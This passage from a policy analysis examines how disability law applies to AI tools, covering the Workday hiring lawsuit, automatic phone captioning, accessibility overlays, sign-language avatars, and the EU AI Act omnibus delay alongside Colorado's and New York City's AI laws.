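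The same reasoning weakens one of Workday's main public defenses. The company told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use "or even identify" protected characteristics such as disability. That would be a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination, but a tool with no information about applicants' health can still screen out people with disabilities.

Lin's March ruling also shows why the loss of agency guidance may matter in court. Workday argued that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not rejected applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court had recently ended the rule that made judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but Lin still found the EEOC's long-standing view persuasive and sided with the plaintiffs. The EEOC's guidance on AI and disability, by contrast, has been withdrawn. In July 2026 Lin refused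 to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In the June ruling, Lin also held that California's employment discrimination law can cover Workday's screening of applicants who live outside California, because the company allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer was also liable.

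### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes of applicants based on race, sex, age and disability, so that a few people could sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's two filings.

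The dispute is about three features of Workday's software. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features, that they were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored the great majority of the people in the collective. The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. According to Workday, employers in both groups rejected the applicants or did not respond.

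If that is right, it is evidence against the software being the cause. But most applicants are rejected or ignored by most employers, so similar stories from both groups don't show that the features made no difference. A proper test would compare how often similar applicants got through with a feature on and with it off. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday do not include applicants' ages.

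A disability class would probably be harder to prove than an age class. Ages can be estimated from graduation dates, such as the 1995 date on Mobley's résumé, but few applicants list depression or asthma. A class also needs a question that can be answered for all its members at once, and a personality test that disadvantages people with anxiety may not affect a cancer survivor with a gap in her work history. Averaging their results would repeat the problem with the 60 applicants above.

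Much of this difficulty is unrelated to the speed of AI. If Workday had stopped developing its software on the day Mobley sued, the records would still lack applicants' ages and employers would still not know who was disabled. Some of the delay also had nontechnological causes. In January 2026 Lin accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of unreasonable delays, which they disputed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). She will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

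### Hospitals and face checks

American health law puts more of the work on the organization that uses the tool. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination in health programs. It covers "patient care decision support tools", which include AI as well as flowcharts and formulas that clinicians work out by hand. From May 2025 the rule required hospitals and other recipients of federal health money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use disability, race, sex, age or national origin as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

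Scores that help intensive care units decide who gets a scarce bed often include a coma scale, which gives points for speaking. A patient who has never spoken because of cerebral palsy loses those points for a reason that has little to do with their chance of survival. The health rule requires the hospital to look for this kind of flaw before anyone complains, whereas a rejected job applicant has to discover it alone.

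The duty to look also has a gap, because it depends on the tool's inputs. It is arguable whether a speech score measures disability, and the duty might not cover a tool that relied on a proxy such as past medical spending. The general ban on discrimination would still apply in both cases, but the patient would again have to prove the harm.

India's Supreme Court decided a case about face checks using law that does not mention them. Banks there often verify new customers by video, with software that asks people to blink to show they are not holding up a photograph. Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack that damaged her eyes and face, could not blink when she tried to open an account in 2023. Others with similar injuries joined her case, and a blind man brought a related one about checks he could not complete without help. A bank that looked only at its overall failure rate would hardly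 have noticed these customers, since almost everyone can blink.

In April 2025 the court ruled that access to digital services is part of India's constitutional right to life and personal liberty. It also relied on the country's 2016 disability rights act. It gave the government and financial regulators 20 directions, which went well beyond the individual complaints. Banks must accept other ways for customers to show they are physically present, and a human official must be able to review and overturn an automated rejection.

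## When AI is used to provide access

A bank could also remove a barrier like Pragya Prasun's with better software, such as a face check that does not depend on blinking. Some researchers hope that AI will remove many such barriers before legislatures address them. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan*, the 2025 response to the White House, supports regulation but predicts that research and innovation will achieve more, because AI advances quickly and legislation is slow.

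AI has already helped many disabled people. The response cites studies in which blind people used generative AI to look things up, create content, get fashion advice and handle mentally tiring tasks. People who speak through a communication device found it helpful for entering text. Neurodivergent users found it could make tasks such as regulating their emotions easier or harder. People who cannot program have built accessibility apps inside ChatGPT, although nobody verifies the apps.

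A hospital that gives a deaf patient an app instead of an interpreter has decided for the patient that the app is good enough, whereas a blind man who asks a chatbot whether his tie matches his shirt judges its answers for himself. Disability law applies to the hospital's decision.

### What the law requires

American governments and businesses that serve the public must communicate effectively with people who have vision, hearing or speech disabilities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's guide *ADA Requirements*, this means communicating with them as effectively as with everyone else. The method required depends on the length, complexity and context of the exchange and on how the person normally communicates. Written notes may be enough when a deaf customer has a simple question about a toaster, but a doctor taking the medical history of a patient who signs will generally need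 an interpreter.

The interpreter must be "qualified", meaning able to interpret effectively, accurately and impartially in both directions, using any specialized vocabulary the conversation needs. The department has a similar test for someone who reads print aloud to a blind person.

The organization chooses the aid, but a government must give primary consideration to what the disabled person asks for. It can refuse if it shows that another method is equally effective, or that the request would be an undue burden or fundamentally change the service. The department encourages businesses to consult the person but does not require it. Corada's *Effective communication*, a copy of an older department manual, explains that a patient who thinks a doctor's choice will not work can sue or complain to the department. Otherwise nobody checks the choice, either in advance or at regular intervals.

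A tool can improve a great deal and still fail this test. Suppose a deaf patient reads automatic captions during a ten-minute appointment in which people speak about 1,500 words. Software with a 4 percent error rate gets about 60 of them wrong. A new version that halves the error rate still gets about 30 wrong, and the patient cannot tell which ones. If one of those errors turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty milligrams", the patient reads the wrong dose, while a hearing patient would have heard the right one.

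Cheap AI tools can increase what small organizations must provide under existing law. A corner shop could reasonably say that hiring a person to type captions was an undue burden, but it can hardly say that about captions that come free with a phone. Large organizations, however, may be tempted to use these tools even where only a more expensive option works.

### Overlays

An overlay changes a web page while a visitor is using it but leaves the underlying page the same. The owner adds a short piece of code to the site, and the overlay then looks for faults such as an unlabeled button and writes a label that the visitor's screen reader can announce. Webdesigner Depot's *FTC Orders accessiBe to Pay $1 Million for Deceptive AI Accessibility Claims* describes accessWidget, accessiBe's main product, as using AI to make such changes in real time.

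This works best when the software can guess what the owner meant. A shopping cart icon is easy to label, but a table with no column headers gives the software much less information.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought a complaint against accessiBe in January 2025. The company had advertised that its product, accessWidget, let every business comply with the ADA and WCAG within 48 hours for $490 a year. In the complaint, which the law firm Fredrikson quotes at length, the FTC alleged that accessWidget had in some cases failed to make menus, headings, tables, images and recordings accessible, and that the company had presented advertising as independent reviews.

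accessiBe settled for $1 million. Under the final order, it may not claim that its automated products can make any website meet WCAG, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. Each later violation could cost up to $51,744. The commissioners accepted the settlement 5–0 in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and the FTC made it final by 3–0 in April 2025, under President Trump. Unlike the EEOC's guidance on hiring software, this action survived the change of government.

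The FTC needed no accessibility rule or AI law to do this, because a general ban on deceptive business practices already covered the claims. But the agency acted slowly. In *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, Roselli (2025) says he had been documenting the company's claims since 2020, in a post that grew to 23,000 words. Meanwhile, disabled people had made tools and guides for blocking the product, and according to Fredrikson, scores of companies that used it had been sued.

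The FTC judged whether accessiBe had evidence for its advertising, so the company can still sell the product, and a blind customer who cannot use a shop's website still has to rely on the ADA. The order binds only accessiBe, and nobody is scheduled to test overlays again. But the order should not go out of date, because accessiBe can repeat its claims if it builds a product that meets them and produces the evidence. The Justice Department found in 2026 that generative AI could not yet reliably repair content at scale, which suggests that accessiBe has not built such a product.

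### Captions for phone calls

Captioned telephone service lets people who can speak but have trouble hearing read the other person's words while they listen. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pays captioning providers by the minute from a fund that phone companies pay into. The service comes under Title IV of the ADA, which requires relay services that are "functionally equivalent" to an ordinary phone call.

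Before 2020 a human assistant helped produce the captions for internet-based calls, usually by repeating the caller's words into speech recognition software trained to recognize the assistant's voice. The FCC had already ruled in June 2018 that providers could use software alone. In the ruling, published in the Federal Register (2018), the FCC reasoned that automatic captions would be faster, cheaper and more private, and would keep working if a storm closed a call center. Congress did not have to change the statute, because it was "neutral as to the technology and method".

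The regulator clearly acted early here. Its ruling came more than four years before ChatGPT and almost two years before the FCC (2020) certified MachineGenius, the first provider to rely only on speech recognition, on May 5, 2020. Automatic captions then quickly became the main kind. The FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024) reports that they made up 43.5 percent of captioned minutes in 2022 and 74.6 percent in 2023, and projects 84.5 percent for 2024.

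However, the FCC had no measure of caption quality. It began asking for ideas on how to measure it before it allowed automatic captions, and proposed standards for accuracy and delay in 2020. In 2023 MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, set up a working group of advocates, providers and academics. In January 2026 the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026) still described the standards as under development.

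MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024) notes that Americans have had captioned phone service since 2004 without any agreed measure of caption quality. Human captioners worked under the same vague standard for well over a decade, so the speed of AI did not create this gap, although automation made it more important.

Measuring caption quality is also hard. The usual method, word error rate, counts every wrong, missing and extra word and divides the total by the number of words spoken. Dropping an "um" counts the same as changing "fifteen" to "fifty". The group proposed testing for delay and, until someone develops a better measure, using word error rate. It agreed unanimously that functionally equivalent captions might not be achievable yet, and that the FCC should keep reassessing its standards as the technology improves.

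#### What providers earned from each kind of caption

The FCC originally paid the same rate whether or not a human helped, so providers had a reason to stop using human assistants. The first two columns below use average costs for 2023. The last two compare rates for the year ending June 2026 with providers' projected costs for 2024, and exclude a supplement that some human-assisted services can receive.

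| Per minute | Automatic, 2023 | Human-assisted, 2023 | Automatic, later rate | Human-assisted, later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1.30 | $1.30 | $1.05 | $1.40 |
| Provider's cost | $0.60 | $1.04 | $0.65 | $1.32 |
| Left over | $0.70 | $0.26 | $0.40 | $0.08 |

The FCC adopted separate rates for automatic and human-assisted captions in 2024, partly because the single rate encouraged providers to limit human captioning even for customers who preferred it. Customers given a choice were increasingly choosing automatic captions, but providers that let customers choose still had a substantially higher share of human-assisted minutes than those that decided for them. By these figures, automatic captions still earn a provider 32 cents a minute more than human-assisted ones, down from 44 cents.

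#### Callers whose speech is unusual

In 2026 the FCC wrote that automatic captions "frequently approach or surpass" the accuracy of human ones, citing tests in its own laboratory. Hamilton Relay, which uses human captioners, told the agency in 2024 that the software had major difficulties with accents, dialects and unusual speech patterns, according to Communications Daily (2024). Hamilton has a commercial interest in this claim, but Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cripping AI*, also cite research in which AI models failed to transcribe stuttered speech.

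Both accounts can be true. Suppose a human captioner gets 4 percent of every caller's words wrong, while software gets 3 percent wrong for 99 callers and 40 percent wrong for one who stutters. The software averages about 3.4 percent, so it does better on the test, but anyone who reads the captions for the caller who stutters understands very little. An average over callers hides this, just as an average over disabled job applicants hid the results for people with speech impairments.

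Accuracy matters even more in IP Relay, in which a person with a hearing or speech disability types and reads while the other party talks. In late 2024 the FCC certified two services that relay these calls entirely with software. Most users of captioned calls can hear some of the conversation, but most IP Relay users have only the text. The FCC has asked whether IP Relay therefore needs a stricter accuracy standard and whether every provider should have to offer a human assistant.

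The FCC has presented automation as better for privacy because no stranger listens to the call. The Action Plan response questions this because human relay operators must keep calls confidential, so people feel safe giving them credit card numbers and medical histories. Software may send the same conversation to a cloud service, though the FCC requires applicants to explain how they will protect it.

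FCC staff judge whether a phone captioning service is functionally equivalent without using a numerical threshold. A certificate usually lasts five years, during which providers must file annual reports and tell the agency about substantial changes. Someone who turns on automatic captions at a public meeting faces no such review and has to judge whether the captions meet the duty to communicate effectively.

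### Image descriptions and repaired documents

A blind person with a smartphone can now get a description of almost any photograph in seconds, including family pictures that no law would have required anyone to describe. The descriptions are sometimes wrong. Tang and colleagues cite research in which models failed to recognize white canes in images, and the Action Plan response mentions software that mistakes a door for a book. It also warns that even perfect text recognition can mislead, since an app could read out a "pool open" sign without mentioning the padlock on the gate.

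Neither work gives an error rate, and a single rate would tell a blind user little, because an app that is wrong about one picture in twenty is useful for sorting holiday photos but dangerous for identifying pills. Tang and colleagues also question who supplies the correct answers. Developers often train and test these systems on descriptions by sighted people, while blind users check a description against what they already know and what they are trying to do. A blind man looking for a particular photo of his daughter may only need to know that it shows a red coat.

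When an organization provides an image description, WCAG requires that description to serve the same purpose as the image. Automated checkers can usually detect whether a description exists, but not whether it is right.

Document repair has the same weakness. The software adds what a screen reader needs, such as headings, a reading order, table labels and descriptions of images. If it turns a scanned physics handout into text but reads 10⁻³ as 10³, the handout may pass every automated check and still give a blind student the wrong number. Software that simplifies text for people with intellectual disabilities can also change its meaning, as the Action Plan response notes.

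The university that posts the handout decides whether the repair is good enough, and no rule requires it to check again. It could learn a lot by having a person compare a random sample of pages with the originals. If one page in fifty had a serious mistake, a sample of 200 pages would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one. If the university misses a mistake, a blind student can complain under the general duty, but first has to realize that the text differs from the page everyone else is reading.

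Repair software is probably still worth using. Without it, many old documents would realistically remain scans that a screen reader cannot read at all, and a university can have people check the pages where mistakes matter most, such as exams.

### Sign language

Captions do not replace sign language for everyone, because sign languages have their own grammar and are the first language of many deaf people. Developers are therefore working on avatars, computer-generated figures that sign.

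The British Deaf Association (2025), which represents users of British Sign Language, is neither for nor against them in principle. It thinks they could greatly increase the number of websites available in sign language, and that they seem to work well in narrow settings such as train station displays. In April 2025, when it wrote, the public could get AI translation from English into British Sign Language but not the reverse, and could not get live AI interpreting in either direction.

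The association mainly distinguishes between recorded and live use. A deaf translator can check a recorded announcement before anyone sees it, but nobody can check a live conversation in advance. Human interpreters also stop to ask what someone meant. One deaf contributor to the paper asked, "If you ask the AI interpreter questions, can they reply?" Another saw privacy as an advantage, since a deaf patient might prefer not to have another person in the room.

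Other organizations are more cautious. WFD and WASLI (2018), the world bodies for deaf people and for sign language interpreters, warned against using avatars to replace human signers. The European sign language interpreters' body, efsli (2025), wants laws that guarantee a human interpreter in healthcare, education and legal matters. It also reports the European Union of the Deaf's complaint that companies sell AI for spoken languages as a help to human interpreters, but AI for sign languages as a replacement for them. Interpreters have jobs at stake, but this complaint comes from an organization representing deaf people, who would be the users.

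Deaf people differ in what they want from AI avatars that interpret for them. *Customizing Generated Signs and Voices of AI Avatars* describes a project in which 15 deaf and hard-of-hearing students developed ideas for an avatar that would interpret between them and hearing classmates.

Officials have not taken a consistent position. AccessibleEU's *AI-Powered Sign Language Interpreter*, on a European Commission website, lists as good practice a system that turns speech into several sign languages. *Artificial Intelligence Driven Sign Language Interpreting Avatars* (Oncins, July 2026) still called sign language interpretation "a major challenge" for AI. No regulator appears to have adopted a quality test for AI signing. The British Deaf Association has called for a deaf-led framework that would set one.

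When an organization provides a human interpreter by video, the U.S. Justice Department requires smooth video, clear sound, staff who know how to set up the system, and a sharp image that shows the interpreter's face, arms, hands and fingers. A signing avatar could meet all these requirements even if its signing made no sense. The law also requires interpreters to be qualified, which would rule out such an avatar, but only if someone objected.

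Resolving a dispute over interpreters in court can take a long time. The White House stopped providing sign language interpreters at press briefings in January 2025, and the National Association of the Deaf sued that May, as Alabama Public Radio's *The White House is sued over lack of sign language interpreters* (2025) reported. According to the association, it won an order requiring interpreters, but the White House appealed, and the appeals court scheduled arguments for October 6, 2026. A patient who objected to an AI avatar might have to go through the same process, though this case does not involve AI.

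The FCC is considering using AI to check the interpreters who relay phone calls for deaf people. In its video relay service, an interpreter voices the deaf caller's signing to a hearing person and signs the reply. The interpreter must still be a qualified person, but the FCC has asked whether providers should have to add automatic captions of what the interpreter says aloud, so that the deaf caller can see whether it matches what they signed.

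### Does naming a result work better than naming a method?

The statute behind captioned calls requires a result, functional equivalence, so the FCC could approve automatic captions in 2018 and automatic IP Relay in 2024 without going back to Congress. One of the FCC's own rules, from 1991, instead specifies two codes for sending text between text telephones, ASCII and Baudot, and ASCII has since become obsolete. In August 2022, T-Mobile's relay service asked the FCC to change the rule, and the agency was still dealing with the request four years later (FCC, 2026).

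A rule that requires a specific method can also protect people. Because the FCC requires a qualified interpreter for video relay, providers cannot switch to avatars on their own, even though skilled interpreters are scarce and software would probably be much cheaper. Captioned calls had no such protection. Once the FCC allowed automatic captions, most captioned minutes moved to software within about five years, before the agency had settled how to measure whether the captions were good enough.

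A rule that names a result therefore lasts longer, but it protects people only if someone can measure the result. Regulators can help by listing what a tester should check. Since August 2026 the FCC has required makers of new devices to keep caption display settings "readily accessible", which it judges by four factors. According to JSI, a telecommunications consultancy, one factor is whether the settings are all in one area of the device. A tester can still check this after a television maker redesigns its menus. Caption accuracy is harder to break into factors, because the same wrong word can be harmless in one call and dangerous in another.

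## Laws written for AI and what they say about disability

The disability statutes and the FCC's captioning rules cover AI because their wording is broad. Since 2019, the European Union and some American states and cities have also passed laws specifically about AI. How much such a law helps a disabled person depends on whether it covers disability, what duties it creates, who owes them and to whom, when they start, and whether lawmakers have since postponed that date.

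### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires some others to be identified as AI, and leaves the rest alone. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a university place, a loan or social benefits. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, and others fall on the deployer, the organization that uses it. If a city buys a résumé ranker, the vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer.

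Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as quoted on Oxford University Press's blog (2024). The ban covers only systems that distort a person's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If a mental health chatbot learns which users have trouble judging prices and steers them toward expensive supplements, its maker could break the ban without intending to, because the effect is enough. But a voice agent that hangs up on callers with slurred speech excludes them without exploiting them, so the ban probably doesn't help them. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

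The current text of Article 16, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, addresses exclusion by requiring providers to ensure that high-risk systems meet the accessibility requirements of two older directives, the European Accessibility Act and a 2016 directive on public sector websites and apps. In an introductory note to the Act, on the same site, lawmakers wrote that providers should do this "by design". Providers that fail to meet the requirements risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

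The words "in accordance with" could mean that a high-risk system has to be accessible only if one of the two directives already covers it, in which case Article 16 mostly adds a larger fine. Or they could extend the directives' requirements to every high-risk system. *EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, treats the article as more than a cross-reference. The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organizations across Europe, pointed out in *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022) that the European Accessibility Act was written so that later laws could borrow its requirements. The broader reading seems better, since lawmakers wrote in the same introductory note that they wanted "full and equal access for everyone". A regulator or court is unlikely to settle the question before the duty starts in December 2027.

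An accessible system can still treat disabled people unfairly. If only recruiters use a résumé ranker, the accessibility requirement in Article 16 of the EU AI Act helps a blind recruiter but not a blind applicant. The applicant has to rely on a separate duty on providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. EU law has banned disability discrimination in employment since 2000, so this duty covers disability without naming it.

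#### The rights impact assessment

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products, and update the assessment when the facts change.

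Article 27 of the EU AI Act doesn't name disability. A benefits office that uses AI to sort claims might describe the affected group in its impact assessment as just "claimants", and never consider people whose impairments make their paperwork look unusual. The article also doesn't require the office to consult disabled people, who would be more likely to think of this.

Many important deployers do not have to do the assessment. It applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain does not have to do one even if it rejects thousands of applicants with a résumé ranker, while a town council must do one to fill a single job with the same software.

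#### Voluntary codes for everything else

For AI in general, *Article 95* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the EU's AI Office and national governments to help companies draw up codes of conduct. The codes can cover "accessibility for persons with a disability", but companies don't have to sign them.

In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, EDF had called for accessibility requirements for all AI systems, arguing that those in the European Accessibility Act would be easy to apply to AI. Lawmakers instead limited the duty to high-risk systems, which left ordinary chatbots without a binding rule. They had been told about the problem two years before they adopted the AI Act.

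### One shop's chatbot under two European laws

Suppose a large online clothing shop has a chatbot that answers questions about sizes, adds items to the basket and arranges returns. The chatbot is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the shop's accessibility duties under that Act are voluntary, with one exception. Since August 2, 2026, customers must be told that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, and that notice must meet any applicable accessibility requirements. The Act does not require the shop to make the rest of the chatbot usable for a blind customer.

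The European Accessibility Act covers online shopping, whether a programmer wrote the chatbot's replies or a language model generates them. The chat window is part of the website through which the shop sells, so a send button that a screen reader cannot identify has probably been a breach since June 28, 2025. The shop might argue that customers can order without the chatbot, but that would be a weak argument if the chatbot were the only way to arrange a return. The shop could also argue that a particular fix would be a disproportionate burden, which is hard to show for a button label.

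Small changes to the example change which law applies:

| Chatbot | Accessibility duty in the AI Act | European Accessibility Act |
|---|---|---|
| Helps customers of a large online shop | Voluntary only | Applies since June 2025 |
| Judges whether a customer can be trusted with credit | From December 2027 | Applies since June 2025 |
| Assigns shifts to the shop's staff based on their past performance | From December 2027, on the broad reading of Article 16 | Doesn't apply, because the users are not consumers |
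| Helps customers of a shop with four staff and a small turnover | Voluntary only | Doesn't apply, because very small service firms are exempt |

Article 16 matters most for the shift-planning chatbot, because the European Accessibility Act does not protect a warehouse worker who cannot read her employer's scheduling tool. She could still ask for a reasonable accommodation, but her employer would be trying to adapt software that someone else designed without considering her needs.

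Neither law does much about the content of the chatbot's answers. If it tells a blind customer that a green sweater is gray, the shop may have broken ordinary consumer law, but the chat window could still be accessible.

### How the digital omnibus changed the dates

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed an AI omnibus, the EU's term for a single law that amends several others. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a version in May 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote on June 16. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated July 8 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, nine days before the main duties for high-risk systems had been due to start.

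| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting disability | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit and benefits | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market | August 2, 2030 | Unchanged |

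The Article 16 accessibility duty and the Article 27 assessment were postponed along with the other high-risk duties, so disabled job applicants will wait 16 months longer for both.

In the final text published by the Council of the EU (2026), lawmakers justified the later date by citing delays in producing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. They wrote that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason. In May 2023, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies to produce technical standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

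A company can comply with the Act without standards, but it must then decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or data quality means and hope that a regulator agrees. That is a fair reason for some delay. The standards were probably also harder to write because AI is new and nobody had long experience of testing a résumé ranker for bias. To that extent, the postponement supports the pacing argument.

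The lack of new standards is a poor reason for postponing the accessibility duty in Article 16 of the EU AI Act. That duty relies on directives from 2016 and 2019, and companies already use the European technical standard EN 301 549 to meet them. A provider of interview software could have labeled its buttons by August 2026 without waiting for a standard on data quality. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for that one line of Article 16, but they postponed the high-risk duties together, and the reasons in the final text don't distinguish between duties that needed new standards and duties that did not.

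Politics also played a part. The omnibus is part of a program to cut regulation that the Commission announced in February 2025 to make the EU more competitive (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a consumer-minded group that campaigns on financial rules, called the approach "deregulate to accelerate" and warned that people could be denied loans because of a biased model without knowing it (Euronews, 2025).

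In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticizes the omnibus from the other direction. Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus's changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. A delay can disappoint both those who want a lighter law and those who want a stricter one, because it leaves the duties much as they were.

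The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start some months after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are better for disabled people because slow committees can no longer postpone the duties by themselves. But lawmakers only asked the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time. If the remaining standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will have the same argument for another extension.

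#### Products that escape for good

The delay will have some effects even after it ends, because high-risk systems that reach the market before the starting date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Under the omnibus, a vendor that sells even one unit of a system before that date can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations.

A company that sells its first copy of a speech-scoring interview program in November 2027 can still sell it to private employers in 2035 without meeting the AI Act's accessibility requirement (Article 16) or checking it for bias as the Act requires, as long as the company does not change the design. Under the original date, these requirements would have applied to the program from its first day. By moving the date, lawmakers gave companies 16 more months to release products that qualify for this exemption, much as the delay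 of the American web rule exempted another year of old PDFs. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

Rapid technological change extends the law's reach here, because a vendor that rebuilds its product around a new model every year will probably make a significant change and lose the exemption. A vendor that sells the same program for a decade will keep it.

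#### A ban in under five months

The omnibus also shows that the EU can act quickly on AI. Lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, citing recent technological developments as a reason. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, less than five months after the date on the regulation. For this ban, lawmakers required companies to take "reasonable and adequate" measures and left the details for later, rather than waiting for a standards committee.

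EDF welcomes the ban but thinks such an important change deserved its own legislative process, with more time for consultation, rather than inclusion in a simplification package.

### The European Disability Forum's objections

EDF opposes most of the package in *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* and the longer *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* (2026). It objects that the delay lets AI go on shaping decisions about jobs, education and benefits without the protections people were promised.

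The duties will also be harder to check once they start. Under the 2024 Act, equality bodies, the national agencies that deal with discrimination, could ask a company directly for documents about a high-risk system. Under the omnibus, these requests must go through the market surveillance authority, which must pass on the information "without undue delay". EDF points out that such authorities are used to technical faults in products and have little experience of discrimination. If they are short of staff, requests will be delayed. The final text does preserve any power that equality bodies have under other laws to approach companies directly. The loss will therefore vary by country, and is probably greatest where equality bodies had few other powers.

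EDF also objects to the weakening of the training duty. Organizations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough, but now must only support their learning. EDF gives the example of an official who decides on disability benefits and doesn't feel confident enough to question the software's recommendation.

Companies that claim an exception from the high-risk category still have to register their systems in an EU database, though with less detail than before. EDF calls this a weaker but still important safeguard. However, Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission had delayed setting up the database until the second half of 2027. Until then, disability organizations will have no central list of the systems they might want to investigate.

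#### Should companies collect data about disability to find bias?

The hardest disagreement is over sensitive data. Providers of high-risk systems could already use information about people's health, including disability, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The omnibus extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to companies that make or use other AI. They don't need the person's consent, but they may use the data only if anonymous or artificial data would not be enough, and they may not reuse or share it.

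EDF opposes the change. It says that mainly industry wanted it, and that companies will mostly decide for themselves whether they have met the conditions. A sign language recording contains a person's face and movements, and a speech sample may come from someone whose voice is easy to identify. EDF thinks fairness requires paying disabled people for such material and giving them control over it, instead of treating them as "free raw material" for somebody else's product.

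Lawmakers had a problem to solve, since employers rarely know which applicants are disabled. One of the lawmakers' examples was a scoring tool that keeps certain groups from getting public permits or licenses.

But the omnibus allows companies to look for bias without requiring any more of them to do so. A vendor worried about what it might find can still choose not to look. Software could be tested on matched recordings from paid volunteers without secretly using anyone's health data, and where that method works, EDF's objection is strong. The method works less well for tools such as those used for benefits, whose bias may appear only in thousands of real decisions.

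### Colorado's law never started

In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. Senate Bill 24-205 covered decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and government services, and listed disability as a protected characteristic.

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. Deployers also had to assess each high-risk system every year. A rejected applicant would have received the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human. Notices had to be in a format accessible to disabled people. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so the applicant could not have sued under it.

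This would have relieved a disabled applicant of much of the burden that Derek Mobley has carried in the Workday case. An employer would have had to check whether AI was screening out disabled applicants before anyone sued, and to explain a rejection without a court order.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators met in special session in August 2025 but could not agree on a revision, so they moved the date to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law keeps notices, explanations and human review but drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Disabled Coloradans can still use the ADA and the state's general discrimination law.

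The original law failed after companies objected to its cost and to the liability it created, and the governor shared some of their concerns. AI had not outgrown the law, which covered any system that was a substantial factor in an important decision, whether a simple scoring formula or a large language model, and never operated long enough to become outdated.

### New York City audits for race and sex only

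New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, after postponing enforcement twice while it wrote the detailed rules. An employer that uses software to make hiring or promotion decisions, or to substantially assist in making them, must have the software independently audited every year and publish a summary of the audit.

The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women, much as the 1978 federal guidelines do. The audit does not cover disability or age. If the interview software that rejected all ten speech-impaired applicants were audited this way, the published table could show no disparity.

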